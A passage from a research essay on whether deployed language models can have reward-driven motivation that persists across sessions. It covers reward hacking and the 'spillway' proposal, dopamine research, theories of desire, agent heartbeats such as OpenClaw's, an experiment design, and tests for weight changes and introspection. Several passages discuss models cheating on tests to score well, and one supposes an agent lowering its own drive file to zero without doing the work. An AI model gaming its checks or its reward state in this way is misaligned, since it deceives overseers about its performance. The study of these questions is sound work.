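Mallen tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, offering choices such as a donation to charity or a chance of getting whatever easy-to-provide thing it wanted most. Claude generally denied having such preferences. That may be true, or training may have taught it to give that answer. Satisfying a model could also lead it to put in less effort, or allow a more dangerous motive to take over once the desire for reward no longer affected its behaviour.

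Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) makes a related proposal, which is to give a model a limited desire to score well on its current task before reinforcement learning starts. If the model then learns to cheat, training will hopefully strengthen this desire instead of something worse. In deployment, a prompt would guarantee the maximum score for any honest attempt. The company wouldn't need to send any reward signal, because the score is like the grade an essay deserves under a marking scheme, which doesn't depend on anyone writing it down.

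This would work only if the cheating came from a desire to score well. A model that ends a program early out of habit, because doing so used to pass the tests, would keep doing it after the promise, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. The promise could therefore help distinguish reward-seeking from habit. But the result would be ambiguous, because the prompt also states what the company wants. A model might stop cheating to comply with that, or keep cheating because it doesn't believe the promise.

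*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* (2026) reports that the method can reduce cheating at test time even when training has encouraged it. But it worked only when the model had a "warm start", a stage of preparation before the main training. Without this, the model cheated as much as it had in training, even when told that its score was assured.

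## What would ongoing motivation require at run time?

In the o3 experiment, a model with fixed weights acted on its beliefs about a grader while receiving no reward. Some theories of desire would count this as wanting to please the grader. Stricter theories require reward to keep changing the system while it runs, and a deployed model would need several extra parts to meet that requirement.

### Reward and motivation in animals

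The stricter theories come from research on animals, which keep learning from reward all their lives. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. A simple version of the temporal difference rule describes what the mouse learns:

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s) \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = V_{\text{old}}(s) + \delta$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the mouse expects from situation $s$ onwards, and $s'$ is the next situation. At first the mouse expects nothing, so cheese worth 1 gives an error of 1, and the value of the sound rises to 1. Next time, the cheese gives an error of 0 because the mouse expected it. The sound now gives an error of 1, since it comes without warning and predicts cheese. If the cheese doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

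In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague described a very similar pattern in macaque brains. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They didn't react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. If a reward comes late, firing dips at the usual time and rises when the reward arrives, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*.

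These signals also cause learning. A rat that has learned that one cue predicts food normally learns little about a second cue presented with it, because the rat already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) calls the error signal essential for changes in synapses, the connections between neurons.

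Reward prediction errors don't explain everything dopamine does. For example, dopamine contributes to learning even when no reward is involved. Dudhabhate and Costa think that researchers may heavily revise the theory or abandon it. But the comparison with language models doesn't depend on the theory's details. An animal never reaches a point, like a model's deployment, after which rewards stop changing its synapses.

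Dopamine also affects how strongly an animal pursues something it has already learned about. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes this "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients who take certain drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. They don't seem to enjoy these activities more, and the compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce the dose. Addiction also suggests that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. If it did, people whose dopamine systems had become more sensitive to a drug should need less of it for the same enjoyment, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* notes that nobody would describe addiction that way.

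"Wanting" can change without any new learning. In one experiment, rats came to find a lever repulsive because it signalled a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. When researchers made the rats crave salt for the first time, the lever immediately became attractive. So an animal's motivation depends on its present bodily state as well as on past rewards. A language model's weights hold the effects of past rewards, but the model has nothing like a bodily state unless software stores one.

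Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for how bodily needs could create reward. The body has a setpoint $h_i^*$ for each variable, such as temperature or glucose. The drive $D$ measures how far the current values $h_{i,t}$ are from the setpoints, and reward is the fall in drive:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m} \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

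The settings $m$ and $n$ determine how quickly the drive rises as a deficit grows. With one variable, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the deficit, so the same snack is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Reducing the deficit from 5 to 4 gives a reward of $25 - 16 = 9$, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives $4 - 1 = 3$.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Otherwise, an equal fall in drive later could cancel out any rise, so an animal would lose no reward overall by getting dangerously cold and warming up again.

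Berridge thinks drive reduction is a poor explanation of what animals find rewarding. Rats work only weakly for food that goes straight into their stomachs, even though it reduces their hunger. Dogs that got all their daily calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Berridge argues that hunger mainly makes food more attractive. Keramati and Gutkin can answer part of this objection, because in their theory the brain estimates the fall in drive partly from taste, and animals can't taste food delivered to the stomach. The dispute matters less for artificial agents, since an engineer can define reward as a fall in a stored number.

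### Theories of desire

The most widely held philosophical theory of desire defines it as a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that, on this theory, Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, such as going to the shop or asking a friend. If she stays at home because shopping is too much trouble, she still wants the mango.

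The definition includes beliefs to exclude habits. A woman can tend to stutter without wanting to, for example. The CoinRun agent that kept running right is a similar case, because there is no sign that it would have tried another way to move right if running had stopped working. The late o3 checkpoint fits the definition better because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

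The definition may still be too broad. If a nervous tennis player believes serving a certain way will cause a double fault, they may become more likely to serve that way, even though they don't want to double fault. The definition may also be too narrow, because people can wish they had never been born, which no action could bring about.

Timothy Schroeder, building on work by Fred Dretske, defines desire in terms of learning instead. To desire p is "to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning". If representing a sunny day as real sets off reward learning in someone's brain, that person desires sunny days. Action and pleasure are normal effects of this process but aren't part of the definition.

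Schroeder's theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept, because nobody acquires the idea of desire by studying reward learning. But Schroeder treats desire as something for science to investigate, so its nature could turn out to be surprising.

On this theory, a language model with fixed weights doesn't have desires of the relevant kind, because its representations don't drive any reward learning. It may not have had them in training either, since a separate reward model or a checking program scored the answers, and the language model's own representation of a good answer didn't have to play any part in the scoring.

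Other theories look at the whole range of typical signs of desire. Functionalists define a desire as an internal state with enough of the usual causes and effects. Interpretationists attribute desires to a whole organism when doing so makes sense of its behaviour, so stable patterns of action could be enough, even if nothing in the system had changed for years. Theories that define desire by pleasure would require a system to have feelings, and we can't tell whether it does from a list of its software parts.

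Philosophers also distinguish standing desires from occurrent ones. Ben may want new skates for months while hardly thinking about them, and this standing desire becomes occurrent when he passes a sports shop and thinks of them. If a fixed model has desires at all, they are like standing desires that sessions repeatedly activate. But Ben's desire goes away once he has the skates, whereas a success doesn't change the model's weights.

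Whether a system is an agent is a separate question. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, in which they imitate correct examples, are not. Both learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs, but reinforcement learning also takes account of an output's consequences. It can therefore produce a system that uses its outputs to change its later inputs and does well over a whole episode.

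A coding agent fits this description when it runs a test to find out what to fix. InstructGPT fits it less well because its training episodes ended after one answer. Butlin's argument is about how a system learned, so a coding agent could still count as an agent after its weights stop changing, whether or not it receives any reward during use.

### Six parts

Suppose that ongoing motivation means that reward keeps changing what the system goes on to do. A system would then need:

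1. A signal that arrives during use, such as a rating or a test result.
2. A stored state that the signal can change. This could be a number, a note or a set of weights.
3. A rule that determines how much a given reward changes the state, and in which direction.
4. A path from the state to action, without which the state is only a record.
5. Persistence, so that the state is still there in the next session.
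6. An occasion to act without a prompt from a user.

Schroeder's definition supplies only the signal, the state and the rule, since it allows a creature that can't act to have desires. The list adds the path because motivation has to affect behavior, and persistence because the motivation has to be ongoing. The occasion to act is the most debatable requirement. A hungry animal looks for food without being asked, but a person who speaks only when spoken to can still want things.

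A dispositional account, which defines desire as a disposition to act, doesn't require the signal, the changeable state or the rule. It still requires something inside the system that can lead to action, but fixed weights can do this, and they persist from session to session. The account doesn't require an occasion to act, since Janet wants the mango even while she sits at home.

### One drive over three sessions

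A very simple program can have all six parts. Suppose an agent sorts a user's files, and a small file on disk stores one number, the drive, which starts at 2. Every morning a timer wakes the program, which adds 2 to the drive. If the total is 4 or more, the program tells a language model to sort any new files and send the user a report. Otherwise it ends the session. The user can rate the work from 0 to 5, and the program subtracts the rating from the drive:

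$$D \leftarrow D + 2 \ \text{ on waking} \qquad D \leftarrow \max(0,\ D - \text{rating}) \ \text{ after a rating}$$

In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the drive is the gap between the agent's target level of approval and its recent level.

| Session | Drive on waking | What the agent does | Rating | Drive saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 + 2 = 4 | Sorts files | 3 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 1 + 2 = 3 | Nothing | None | 3 |
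| Wednesday | 3 + 2 = 5 | Sorts files | 1 | 4 |

If the user had given Monday's work a 0, the program would have saved a drive of 4. On Tuesday the drive would have been 6, and the agent would have sorted files that morning too. So Monday's reward changes Tuesday's behaviour, even though the language model's weights stay the same.

The good rating makes the agent less active the next day, as a meal makes an animal less hungry. A policy gradient would instead make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The drive also affects only whether the agent works, not which job it chooses. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses each fall in drive to learn which actions are worth taking.

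The program could do the same by storing a value for each job and updating it with MemRL's rule. With a starting value of 0 and a step size of 0.5, sorting files would be worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ after Monday and $1.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 1.5) = 1.25$ after Wednesday. If summarising email had a value of 2 by then, the agent would do that job on Thursday.

### Removing one part at a time

Without the ratings, the agent's state in the simple version changes only because time passes. Its drive is 4 on Monday, 6 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday, so it sorts files every morning whatever the user thinks of the results.

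The agent also works every morning if the program resets the drive to 2 at the start of each session. A rating then lowers the drive only until the session ends, much as a score typed into a chat can affect only that conversation.

If the program stores no number, a rating has nothing to change, and the timer can only give the same instruction every day. If it stores the number but has no rule for changing it, the drive stays at 2 and the agent never works. The program could still log the ratings, and a language model that received the log might infer that the user was unhappy and that more sorting was needed. The model would then be supplying the missing rule, though smaller models often make little use of scores in their context.

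Without the path, the program no longer checks the drive before deciding what to do. The drive's value could still rise and fall, but it would not affect the agent.

The timer matters least for learning. Without it, the program updates the drive only when the user opens a session, but an earlier rating can still affect what the agent does in that session. If the user is away for a month, though, the agent does nothing until they return, however high the drive was when they left.

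The six parts may not be sufficient for a motive. One could fairly object that the full version is hardly more impressive than a thermostat, that its language model just follows an instruction when one arrives, and that calling its number a drive doesn't give it a motive. Schroeder's theory, for one, also requires the system to represent what it desires, and the program represents only a number. The parts are still useful as a minimum, because a system that lacks the signal, the state or the rule can't have a motive that reward keeps changing.

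Even a system with all six parts might not want reward. If the agent could edit the file, it could lower its drive to 0 without sorting anything. Whether it would do so depends on its goal. De Font-Reaulx points out that reward has two separate roles: it updates the agent's values, and in standard reinforcement learning it is also what the agent is supposed to maximise.

De Font-Reaulx thinks these jobs are separate in people. Reward signals give the mind evidence about a quantity called basic value, just as light on the retina gives evidence about how far away an object is. People pursue basic value rather than the signal, the way they see the object rather than the light. An agent built like this would have no reason to write 0 in the file, since that would only mislead it about how well it was doing. But an engineer could use the same six parts to build an agent that aims for the number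 itself.

### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the list to the main ways of deploying a language model.

| Arrangement | Signal during use | State it can change | Rule | Path to action | Persists | Acts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Reactions typed into the chat | Context | Only the model's own processing of the text | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot with notes | Reactions typed into the chat | Saved notes | A model decides what to write down | Yes | Yes | No |
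| Agent with reward-weighted memory, such as MemRL | Test results or ratings | Values of memories | A formula | Yes, through retrieval | Yes | Only with a timer |
| Product retrained every few hours, as Composer was | Reactions from many users | Shared weights | Gradient update | Yes | Yes | Only with a timer |
| Model updated for one user, as in OpenClaw-RL | That user's replies | That user's weights | Gradient update | Yes | Yes | Only with a timer |

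Notes are a borderline case. When a chatbot saves a preference from a user's complaint, the complaint has changed a lasting state, but the chatbot would save the same note if the user had stated the preference without judging any answer. A stronger reaction also doesn't necessarily lead to a bigger change, whereas MemRL's formula determines the size of each change.

With Composer, the whole service learns but a single running copy doesn't, so it is hard to say which would have the motivation. Anyone who thinks motivation belongs to an individual would have to decide whether that individual is one copy, one checkpoint or the whole service. A model updated for one user mostly avoids this problem, because the same person supplies the rewards and gets the changed behaviour.

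On the dispositional account, any of the five could have motivation, even the plain chatbot. Its weights would only need to produce the right pattern of behavior, such as the reward-seeking that past training may have left in o3.

Only an occasion to act is missing in the last three rows, and this is the easiest part to add. OpenClaw, the personal agent that OpenClaw-RL works with, already has a timer.

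### Goal files and scheduled wake-ups

OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files and messaging apps. Much of what makes the agent seem like a continuing character comes from ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *agent workspace* describes two files, AGENTS.md for rules and priorities and SOUL.md for the agent's persona and tone. The software loads both in every session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes such files as a lightweight framework that gives a language model "persistent identity, memory, and capabilities".

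Other files hold what the agent has learned. USER.md contains the user's preferences, written as instructions, and MEMORY.md contains lasting facts and decisions. The agent also keeps daily notes, which it can search. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state".

The timer, a feature called the heartbeat, runs the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. That makes 48 or 24 runs a day if nothing else is going on. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the standard prompt, which the software sends as though the user had typed it. The prompt contains instructions to follow a short checklist if there is one, and not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a code that the software hides from the user.

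In an earlier version of the heartbeat, the checklist was a file called HEARTBEAT.md. One example checklist included checking the inbox for anything urgent and, if a task was blocked, writing down what was missing. If the file existed but was empty, the software skipped the wake-up without running the model, so the agent had no chance to look for something to do.

A newly installed OpenClaw therefore does less unprompted than users might expect from its timer. Users have to opt in to proactive behaviour, such as regular inbox checks, by setting up scheduled jobs. The model can create jobs too, because the standard prompt tells it to use a scheduling tool for recurring tasks. It can also save a "standing intent", which takes effect when a certain event occurs. A job or intent saved in one session can thus cause the model to run again in a later one without a new message from the user.

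Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes wake-ups similar to OpenClaw's for an agent called Hermes, which can also stay silent when it has nothing to report. Hermes's wake-ups work only while the program that owns the session is running.

OpenClaw thus has persistence, a path from stored text to action, and occasions to act unprompted. In its standard form, it lacks a rule by which reward changes what it stores. The closest thing is a nightly process that decides which short-term notes to copy into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* lists six signals that make up each note's score:

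| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance when retrieved | 0.30 |
| Number of short-term signals | 0.24 |
| Variety of searches that found it | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Richness in concepts | 0.06 |

None of these measures whether a task succeeded or whether the user was pleased. OpenClaw's documentation mentions "reinforcement signals", but these give a small boost to notes that came up in earlier stages of the same process.

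Complaints can still affect the agent as text, for instance through an instruction in USER.md. Standard OpenClaw would therefore count as a chatbot with notes and a timer in the table of arrangements. If it kept the user's inbox under control for months and found new ways to do so when the old ones failed, an interpretationist might well say that it wants to keep the inbox under control. On Schroeder's theory it wouldn't want this, because no reward learning is taking place.

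The goals are also not tied to a particular model. Users can choose a different model for heartbeats than for ordinary chats, so one model may write down a goal and another may act on it later. OpenClaw can also import memory files from other assistants, including Claude Code, but it stores them separately from MEMORY.md and the agent has to search for them. Users can remove the goals by deleting the files and scheduled jobs.

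Adding the missing rule wouldn't take much work. A user could store the file-sorting agent's drive in the heartbeat checklist, along with a short script that lowers the drive after good ratings. To make reward change the weights as well, the user could run OpenClaw-RL with the heartbeat switched on. The system would then have all six parts, and a rating could affect what it did unprompted the next day.

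## What evidence would show a reward-driven state across sessions?

The builder of the file-sorting agent can open its file and read the drive. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can't do that, and has to infer from its behaviour whether reward has changed anything the system stores. A convincing case would show four things:

1. The system's behaviour changed.
2. The change outlasted the session in which the reward arrived.
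3. Reward caused the change. The same conversations would not have produced it without the rewards, or with the rewards attached to different answers.
4. The change is in an identified place, such as a saved note or a particular set of weights.

A chatbot that remembers a user's name meets every condition except the one about reward. The refund-offering agent met most of the conditions, but nobody reran it on the same history with different ratings.

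### An experiment with two answer formats

Suppose a researcher wants to test a chatbot that has a memory. The researcher needs two answer formats that are equally good, so that a difference in quality can't explain why the chatbot uses one more often. Numbered lists and short paragraphs would work for everyday questions, such as how to keep basil alive. In a pilot study, the researcher picks questions that the chatbot answers with a list about half the time when it has no information about the user.

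Each account then goes through 20 training sessions, with a script playing the user. In every session, the script asks two questions and requests a list for one and a paragraph for the other. After each answer, it types a score and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down to match, without giving a reason. In half of the accounts, lists get 9 out of 10 and paragraphs get 2, and in the other half the scores are reversed. Every account therefore receives 20 lists, 20 paragraphs, 20 high scores and 20 low ones, and the groups differ only in which format earned the high scores.

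For the test, the script opens a fresh session and asks a new question without requesting a format or giving a score. A program counts how often the answer is a list. In ChatGPT, the researcher can use temporary chats, which can draw on existing memories if the user allows it but don't create or update them. The researcher can therefore test an account ten times without changing its stored memories.

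Five further conditions help to explain any difference between the groups:

- With memory off, the script asks the test questions in temporary chats that can't use memories.
- New accounts that have never given a rating answer the same questions.
- A third group has the same conversations with the scores shuffled, so that lists and paragraphs get high scores equally often. With an open system, the researcher can load identical transcripts and change only the scores.
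- After the first test, half of each rewarded group has 20 more sessions with the scores reversed.
- The other half has 20 more sessions with no scores.

The shuffled group matters because Kwon and colleagues found that earlier attempts can help a model about as much with flipped rewards as with true ones. If the chatbot starts using more lists after any 20 sessions of this kind, list use will rise in the shuffled group too.

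The table gives the prediction for each place where reward might act. "Yes" means that the chatbot favours the format that earned high scores.

| What reward changes | Memory on | Memory off | New account | Scores reversed | Scores stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Saved notes | Yes | No | No | Flips when the notes change | Stays |
| Values of memories, as in MemRL | Yes | No | No | Flips gradually | Stays, or fades if a missing score counts as 0 |
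| Weights for one user | Yes | Yes | No | Flips gradually | Stays, or fades with further training |
| Weights shared by all users | No | No | No | No | No |

The experiment can't detect learning in shared weights, because half of the accounts push the weights towards lists and the other half towards paragraphs. The researcher could instead reward lists in every account and test new accounts before and after the next release. But a few hundred accounts would have almost no influence among millions of users, so the researcher would probably find nothing even if the company trained on every click.

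Here are some invented results, as the percentage of answers that were lists:

| Test | Lists rewarded | Paragraphs rewarded | Scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 20 sessions, memory on | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After 20 sessions, memory off | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 20 more sessions, scores reversed | 42% | 58% | – |
| After 20 more sessions, no scores | 60% | 40% | – |

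The chatbot's behaviour changed, and the change appeared in fresh sessions. Reward caused the change, because the groups had the same questions and formats, and the preference flipped when the scores did. The test before training also matters, because a preference that was there from the start could not have come from these scores. The o3 experiment showed that a model can act on beliefs about what a grader rewards even when it receives no reward.

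The effect disappears with memory off, so the researcher looks in the memory store and finds a note that the user prefers numbered lists. Deleting the note from some accounts should bring them back to 50%. Typing the same note into new accounts should raise them to 60%. If both happen, the change is stored in the note.

Notes are still a borderline case, since the user could have stated the preference without rating anything. Two variations would help. In the first, the script clicks the thumbs but types no score. If the preference still appears, some software must be using the clicks. In the second, the good format gets a score of 6 instead of 9. This should produce a smaller change in a value like MemRL's, but it might not change the wording of a note.

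### How many sessions are enough?

If the true proportions of lists in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard formula for the number of test sessions per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference between 60% and 40% takes about 95 sessions per group. Comparing either rewarded group with the shuffled group takes about 385 per group, because the difference is half as large, such as 60% against 50%.

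These figures treat every session as independent, but sessions on the same account share a memory store. If the software saved a note for one account and none for another, the first account's ten test sessions will tend to agree with each other. The researcher has to multiply $n$ by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of test sessions per account and $\rho$ is the correlation between sessions on the same account. With ten sessions per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the 95 sessions become 181 and the 385 become 732. With a correlation of 1, ten sessions on one account are worth no more than one, and the researcher needs 95 or 385 separate accounts per group.

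At a correlation of 0.1, 74 accounts per group would be enough for the harder comparison, or 296 in total for three trained groups and a group of new accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit that planned 1,120 automated accounts but deployed only 826 because the rest failed verification at sign-up. At that rate, the researcher would have to create about 400 accounts to get 296.

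### Checking whether the weights changed

Anyone who runs an open model can check whether its weights changed by hashing them, along with any adapter, before and after the 20 training sessions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change that string. If the hashes match, a weight update can't explain the chatbot's preference.

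Users of a commercial service don't have the model's weights file. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes three levels of certainty about which model gave an answer. At the lowest level, the researcher has only a model's name, and the provider may reassign a name such as "chat-latest" to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records another such change to "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026. At the middle level, the researcher uses a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change. At the highest level, the researcher runs the model on their own hardware, identifies the weights by a hash, and keeps the serving software fixed as well.

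A pinned version is useful if the researcher builds the memory store and connects it to the model. But the researcher still has to trust the provider to keep that version unchanged, so several groups have developed external tests for changes.

The most sensitive ones use token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times on two occasions and average the log-probability of each token. The test statistic is the average difference across $K$ tokens:

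$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If two tokens averaged −0.5 and −1.0 on the first occasion and −0.6 and −0.8 on the second, $S$ is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. To find out whether 0.15 is unusual, a program pools all the samples, splits them at random many times and counts how many splits give a value of at least 0.15. If fewer than 5% do, the researcher can conclude that something changed.

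Most services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. With the sampling temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on these prompts its output varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make the output consistent. They sample five such prompts three times each. If the tie is even, the three samples for one prompt match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts only about once in a thousand times ($0.25^5$), so matching samples on every prompt are good evidence of a change.

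Other tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. It counts how many token positions match in pairs of answers, both from the same source and from different sources. If the service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the two models probably differ.

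In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses requests with one-word answers, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models favour some answers over others, and their preferences differ. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 samples.

| Test | What it needs from the service | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues) | Log-probabilities | AUC of 0.915 |
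| Nearly tied tokens (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) | Text, at temperature zero | AUC of 0.90 overall, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning |
| Comparison with a trusted copy (Gao and colleagues) | Text | Median power of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | Text | Equal error rate of 7.3%, or 10.6% with about 120 queries |

An AUC of 0.915 means that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects the right model as often as it wrongly accepts another one. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tests were designed for different tasks. On the small changes that the log-probability test detected well, Gao and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.670. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that the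 method's power stayed below 20% when a provider replaced a small model with a compressed version.

The log-probability test could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it had difficulty detecting training with low-rank adapters. On a small Qwen model, one step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This limits the test's use for detecting personal weights, because a company that gave each user their own weights would probably use adapters.

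In the two-format experiment, the researcher would run these tests on both groups with memory off. A difference between the groups would suggest personal weights, while the same shift in every account would suggest a new version of the model. Chat apps generally don't offer log-probabilities or a temperature setting, so the researcher could use only the tests that rely on ordinary text. Bruckner turned off the models' reasoning and sent a fixed system prompt, so the method may be less accurate in an app that allows neither.

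### Other changes that look like learning

Served models often change for reasons unrelated to a particular user's ratings. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used nearly tied tokens to find lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that the same named model's stability varies widely between and within providers.

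A model's behaviour can also change between sessions because the company has updated it. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT from different months and found that its behaviour had drifted. Suppose a new version raises the use of lists from 50% to 60% for everyone. A user who had been rewarding lists would see the increase they hoped for, even though their rewards didn't cause it. In the experiment, the use of lists would also rise to 60% on the accounts that rewarded paragraphs, so the difference between the groups would still be zero. This comparison works only if the researcher tests all the groups over the same period. A company may also give a new version to some accounts first, which is another reason why sessions on one account aren't independent.

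Even without random sampling, identical requests can get different answers from the same weights. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware rounds its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Zhu and Zhang measured how often a model's rankings change when a request is repeated. They asked a model to rank ten candidates, repeated 100 identical requests a day later, and got the same ranking 78 times. They first called the changes "overnight drift". But when they repeated the requests several times a day, rankings matched 80.5% of the time within the same day and 80.0% across different days, so waiting overnight made little difference. Requiring all ten positions to match is also a strict standard,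 and the top choice in the original test stayed the same 95% of the time.

They then ran an open model on their own server, with a recorded hash and software designed to prevent batching effects. Adding other traffic to the server raised disagreement from 1.28% to 10.75%. Batching probably doesn't explain every such difference, since experiments cited in *API-TAIL* (2026) show that changing the serving software can also change outputs when the weights are fixed. This randomness affects both groups in the two-format experiment, so it makes a real effect harder to find but shouldn't favour the rewarded format. It is a bigger problem for a user who takes one changed answer as proof that the model has learned.

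Hidden memory is harder to deal with. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Turning memory off still leaves some limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, though questions about basil are unlikely to trigger them. If a preference for lists survived with memory off, hidden memory could explain it as well as personal weights could. The researcher could turn off the use of past chats and test again after a month, because OpenAI schedules the information it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

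People also change how they ask. Someone who likes lists may start writing "give me the steps", and the chatbot will use more lists without having learned anything. Memory might encourage such changes. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial comparing people who used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions with people who used one that didn't, partly to find out whether memory led people to share more intimate details. A user who shares more gives the model more information, so the answers could improve for that reason alone. The two-format experiment avoids this problem by using a script. With real users, a researcher could send their questions from the first week again in fresh sessions and compare the answers.

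### Asking the model whether it felt rewarded

The chatbot's own answer about whether it felt rewarded would be weak evidence, because if the scores are in its context or notes, it can work out a plausible answer from the text. The researcher could check this by giving the same text to a fresh copy that was never scored itself. If the copy also said it had enjoyed the high scores, the original's answer wouldn't show access to any inner state.

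Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a similar idea to re-examine earlier evidence of introspection. In some earlier studies, models had learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that used only the input text did as well or better, so the models might not have needed access to their activations. In other studies, models had detected when researchers added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported an intervention in this condition too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than specifically a change to their activations.

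Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested models' ratings of their own feelings more directly. They held 100 conversations with each of eight models and trained probes to measure four states, including wellbeing, interest and focus, from the models' activations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. Over ten turns, the average ratings for those three states rose while the probe scores fell.

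Even where ratings and probes agreed significantly, the state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the state after it. Asking the question changed what the probes measured, as did asking about the length of the last reply. Larger models did no better, but the largest had only 27 billion weights, so the strongest current models could be different.

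Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes report their internal states accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes, but not consistently, report a concept that researchers have added to their activations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions according to hidden preferences. With enough training, some models could describe those preferences accurately without having been trained to describe them. These models used more similar internal computations for deciding and reporting than the less accurate models did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

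*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a model's report about its internal state to meet four conditions to count as introspective. The report must be accurate and causally depend on the state. That influence must stay internal, which rules out a model inferring its state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. Even if a chatbot's claim to have felt rewarded met all four conditions, it would describe only the activations at the time of the question and wouldn't show that anything had lasted since the previous session.

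Choices can be more informative than reports. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe two "zones" with meaningless names. They then reprocessed the same text while adding a pattern of activations associated with positive or negative feelings, but only during the passages about one zone. They switched this off before the model chose a zone. The visible text was identical in every condition and only the KV cache differed, so the difference in choices must have come from the cache:

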